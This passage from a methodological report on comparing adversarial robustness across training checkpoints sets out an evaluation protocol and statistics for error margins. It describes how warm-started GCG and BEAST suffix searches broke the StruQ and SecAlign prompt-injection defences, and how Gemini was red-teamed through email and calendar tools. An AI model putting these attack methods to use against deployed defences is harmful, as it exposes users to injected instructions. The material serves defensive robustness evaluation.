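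The developer has to apply the same rule to checkpoint 0. If the combined attacks succeed on 94% of items there, the attack success rate falls by 9 percentage points instead of 20. The developer should also use the same number of attacks and tries at each checkpoint.

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) used a similar rule to judge attacks on image classifiers. For each image, they took the smallest successful perturbation that any of about 100 attack implementations found. No single attack matched these combined results on every model tested.

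### A protocol for comparing checkpoints

The cases suggest the following procedure:

1. Fix the threat model before testing, including the system prompt, sampling settings and number of tries. Use the same judge for every checkpoint, and have people check a sample of its verdicts at each one.
2. Divide the test items into three sets: one for developing attacks, one for choosing between them (the validation set) and one for the final results (the held-out set).
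3. Choose attacks from several families, such as gradient-based search, search without gradients, rewriting by a language model, and human attackers.
4. Give every checkpoint the same attack budget and the same allowance for tuning, but tune the settings separately for each.
5. Start some searches from old attacks and others from scratch.
6. Keep all attacks in a shared pool, including those that failed on their own checkpoint, and run the pool on every checkpoint.
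7. Choose attacks and settings on the validation items. On the held-out items, report the success of each attack and the success by any attack.

Before trusting a comparison, the developer can test the procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise. It adapts an earlier method that also included positive controls, which are cases with a known difference that the test should detect. For attacks, the null test could compare two complete evaluations of one checkpoint, and the positive control could be a checkpoint deliberately made easier to attack.

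An attack can succeed far more often when its optimization starts from an older attack. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, examined StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that fine-tune a language model to ignore instructions planted in its data. They optimized a suffix against an early fine-tuning checkpoint, used the result as the starting point for the next checkpoint, and repeated this up to the final model. This raised GCG's success rate from near zero to as high as 100% on StruQ and 96% on SecAlign. With the gradient-free BEAST, success rose from 0% to 80%.

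In most of these tests, the attacker only had to make the model begin its answer with "Hacked", which is easier than stealing a particular passport number. But the same goal had looked almost impossible when the search started from scratch, so the low success rates were largely due to the search.

V depends on the inputs that the threat model allows, not on how someone found them, so it doesn't change if real attackers lack the intermediate checkpoints. Access to checkpoints does matter for a claim about attackers with limited knowledge. Yang and colleagues therefore also built approximate checkpoints by interpolating between the weights of the undefended and defended models, and found that these could serve the same purpose. An attacker can build these when both sets of weights are public.

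*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes other training methods that, like Zheng and colleagues' method, reuse perturbations from earlier epochs. A model trained this way may have learned to resist attacks that begin from those perturbations, so an evaluator should also start attacks from other points. Cold starts are also useful when attacking language models and game-playing programs, because a search that begins with a known exploit may only refine it.

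Attacks from robust intermediate checkpoints are especially worth keeping. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks made on adversarially trained image models transfer better than those made on ordinary models, and transfer best to other adversarially trained models. If a model becomes robust halfway through training, attacks from that point will probably test later checkpoints better than attacks from the beginning.

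Choosing the attack prompt on validation items and scoring it on separate test items prevents a lucky result from becoming the reported score. The Gemini researchers had a validation set but chose the best prompt by its test score. If an attack produced 20 prompts that each succeeded half the time, independently of one another, the highest score among them on 500 test conversations would average about 54%. Choosing the prompt on the validation set would remove that 4-point bias.

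It also helps to keep some kinds of task out of training and use them for testing. Gemini 2.5's adversarial training included the email tool but not the calendar tool, and the strongest fresh attack lost far less of its success on calendar tasks than on email tasks. The tasks differ in other ways, but a developer who tested only email would have had no reason to suspect that robustness had improved so little on calendar tasks.

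### Sampling error and paired comparisons

Every success rate comes from a limited number of test items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error for independent items that each count as a success or failure:

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n]

With a success rate of 45% on 200 items, the standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55/200) ≈ 0.035. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 7 points, so the interval runs from 38% to 52%. Halving the margin would take four times as many items.

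Suppose the next checkpoint scores 35% on the same 200 items. If the developer treats the two results as independent samples, the margin on the 10-point fall is 9.6 points, barely enough to exclude no change. But the developer knows what happened to each item. Perhaps the attack stopped working on 25 items and started working on 5. For each item, let d be the change in success: −1, 0 or 1. The standard error of the average change is

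SE = √[Var(d)/n] = √(0.14/200) ≈ 0.026

The margin is now 5.2 points, so the 10-point fall is clear. Pairing helps because most items gave the same result at both checkpoints. If the attack had stopped working on 60 items and started working on 40, the fall would still be 10 points, but the margin would be 9.7. Miller recommends paired comparisons wherever two models answer the same questions, because the questions that are hard for one model usually overlap to some extent with those that are hard for the other.

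These formulas give margins that are too small when attack items are related, as they often are. If 200 prompts come from 20 templates, a model that learns to resist one template may resist all ten of its prompts. The standard errors should therefore be clustered by template. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the unclustered one.

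*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing's finding that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If a reported margin of 7 points is too small by that much, the correct margin is about 12 to 18 points.

Sampling several answers to each prompt reduces the noise from a language model's random outputs. In an example by Miller where difficulty is spread evenly across questions, sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the variance of the average score. Further answers help less, because the choice of questions still contributes noise. Miller advises against making the model less random to reduce the noise, since that changes the behaviour under test.

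Comparing many checkpoints also raises the chance of finding a false difference. Ten checkpoints make 45 pairs, so even if robustness never changed, tests at the usual 5% level would produce about two false differences on average. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, fits one statistical model to all the scores and concludes that ranking claims need both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons. A developer can also reduce these errors by choosing a few comparisons in advance, such as between the start and end of each training stage.

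To claim that attack success rose by no more than 5 points, the developer should set that limit before the test and check that the whole confidence interval for the change lies below it. Failing to detect a change does not show that robustness stayed the same. If the measured change is zero with a margin of error of 7 points, a rise of 7 points is still plausible.

### Repeating the attack and the training

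Running the attack again with different random seeds shows how much a result depends on luck in the search, which testing more items does not. Because an attacker can keep the best of several searches, the developer should report both the average success rate of a single search and how often at least one search succeeds, using the same number of searches at each checkpoint.

Repeated attacks are enough to support a claim about one particular model, but a claim that a training method improves robustness also needs repeated training runs. Suppose three runs reduce attack success by 30, 25 and 5 points. The average fall is 20 points, but with three runs the 95% margin of error is about 33 points. The evidence that the method works in general is therefore weak, even if each fall is measured precisely on thousands of items.

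Large language models are usually too expensive to train several times, but the developer can still report what happened in one run. Training smaller models several times, or repeating only the final training stage, can give some idea of how much results vary, though the variation may be different at full scale.

### Which checkpoints to attack

Running the full protocol on every checkpoint is rarely practical, but replaying a frozen suite takes very little compute. Replaying 200 saved attacks once on each of 50 checkpoints takes 10,000 queries, less than a twentieth of what GCG typically needs to optimize one suffix. A developer can therefore replay the frozen suite often and run fresh attacks on fewer checkpoints.

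Fresh attacks are most useful at the start and end of each training stage, after a change in the data or learning rate, and on any checkpoint that might be released. They should also be run when the frozen score changes suddenly, whether it rises or falls, because a fall may be transfer decay. The developer should also choose some checkpoints for fresh attacks in advance, since a loss of robustness may leave the frozen score unchanged.

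Testing at wide intervals can miss a sudden collapse in robustness. In Pan's CIFAR-10 runs, most of the robust accuracy disappeared within a fifth of an epoch. A developer who ran full attacks every ten epochs would learn only that the model had collapsed sometime in the last ten. If saved checkpoints divided those ten epochs into 64 intervals, repeatedly testing the middle checkpoint of the remaining range would narrow the collapse to one interval in six more tests. But if robustness fell and recovered between the two full attacks, both results could look normal, and the developer would have no reason to investigate.

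For image classifiers, a ten-step PGD attack on a few hundred images can fill some of the gaps, although it can fail too. For language models, the attacks that need less compute can run more often. In experiments by Ehghaghi and colleagues, PAIR and the template attack each took 0.5 to 1 GPU-hour per run on 200 requests, while GCG took 3 to 10.

Some proposed screens do not attack the model. *Auto-ART* describes one that measures how well a classifier internally separates images of different classes. It is about 30 times faster than an attack, and its rankings have a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81 with AutoAttack's. At 0.81, the two methods would order about one pair of models in ten differently. Neighbouring checkpoints are often similar, so they may be among the hardest pairs to order. The original validation covered only convolutional image classifiers, so it is too early to rely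 on the measure for language models.

A developer can build an attack using different checkpoints from the ones whose robustness they report. Yang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing intermediate checkpoints for their warm starts and found that selecting them by gradient size gave the best balance between attack success and computation. But their goal was to break the final model, so this rule may not be the best way to find a temporary loss of robustness.

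### Equal budgets and unequal attacks

Giving each checkpoint the same budget makes a comparison fairer but does not ensure that the attacks are equally effective. Cinà and colleagues allowed every attack at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both predictions and gradient calculations. They then scored each attack by how close it came to the best results any attack found, over a range of perturbation sizes.

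In one CIFAR-10 comparison, the improved PGD from AutoAttack scored 90.9% in its original code but 26% in a popular library. The library's version started from five random points instead of one, so it used up the budget before trying smaller perturbations. On ImageNet, the original code scored lower, with 36% and 39% under two measures of perturbation size, while another library's version, which used a different loss, scored 96% and 97%.

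A single attack program with fixed settings may also suit an early checkpoint better than a late one. Tuning it separately for each checkpoint reduces this problem, and plotting attack success against budget helps show what remains of it. If success has levelled off at checkpoint 0 but is still rising at checkpoint 2 when the budget runs out, checkpoint 2 will look more robust than it would against a longer attack. The developer can extend the search on both checkpoints until neither curve is rising, or limit the claim to attackers with the budget tested.
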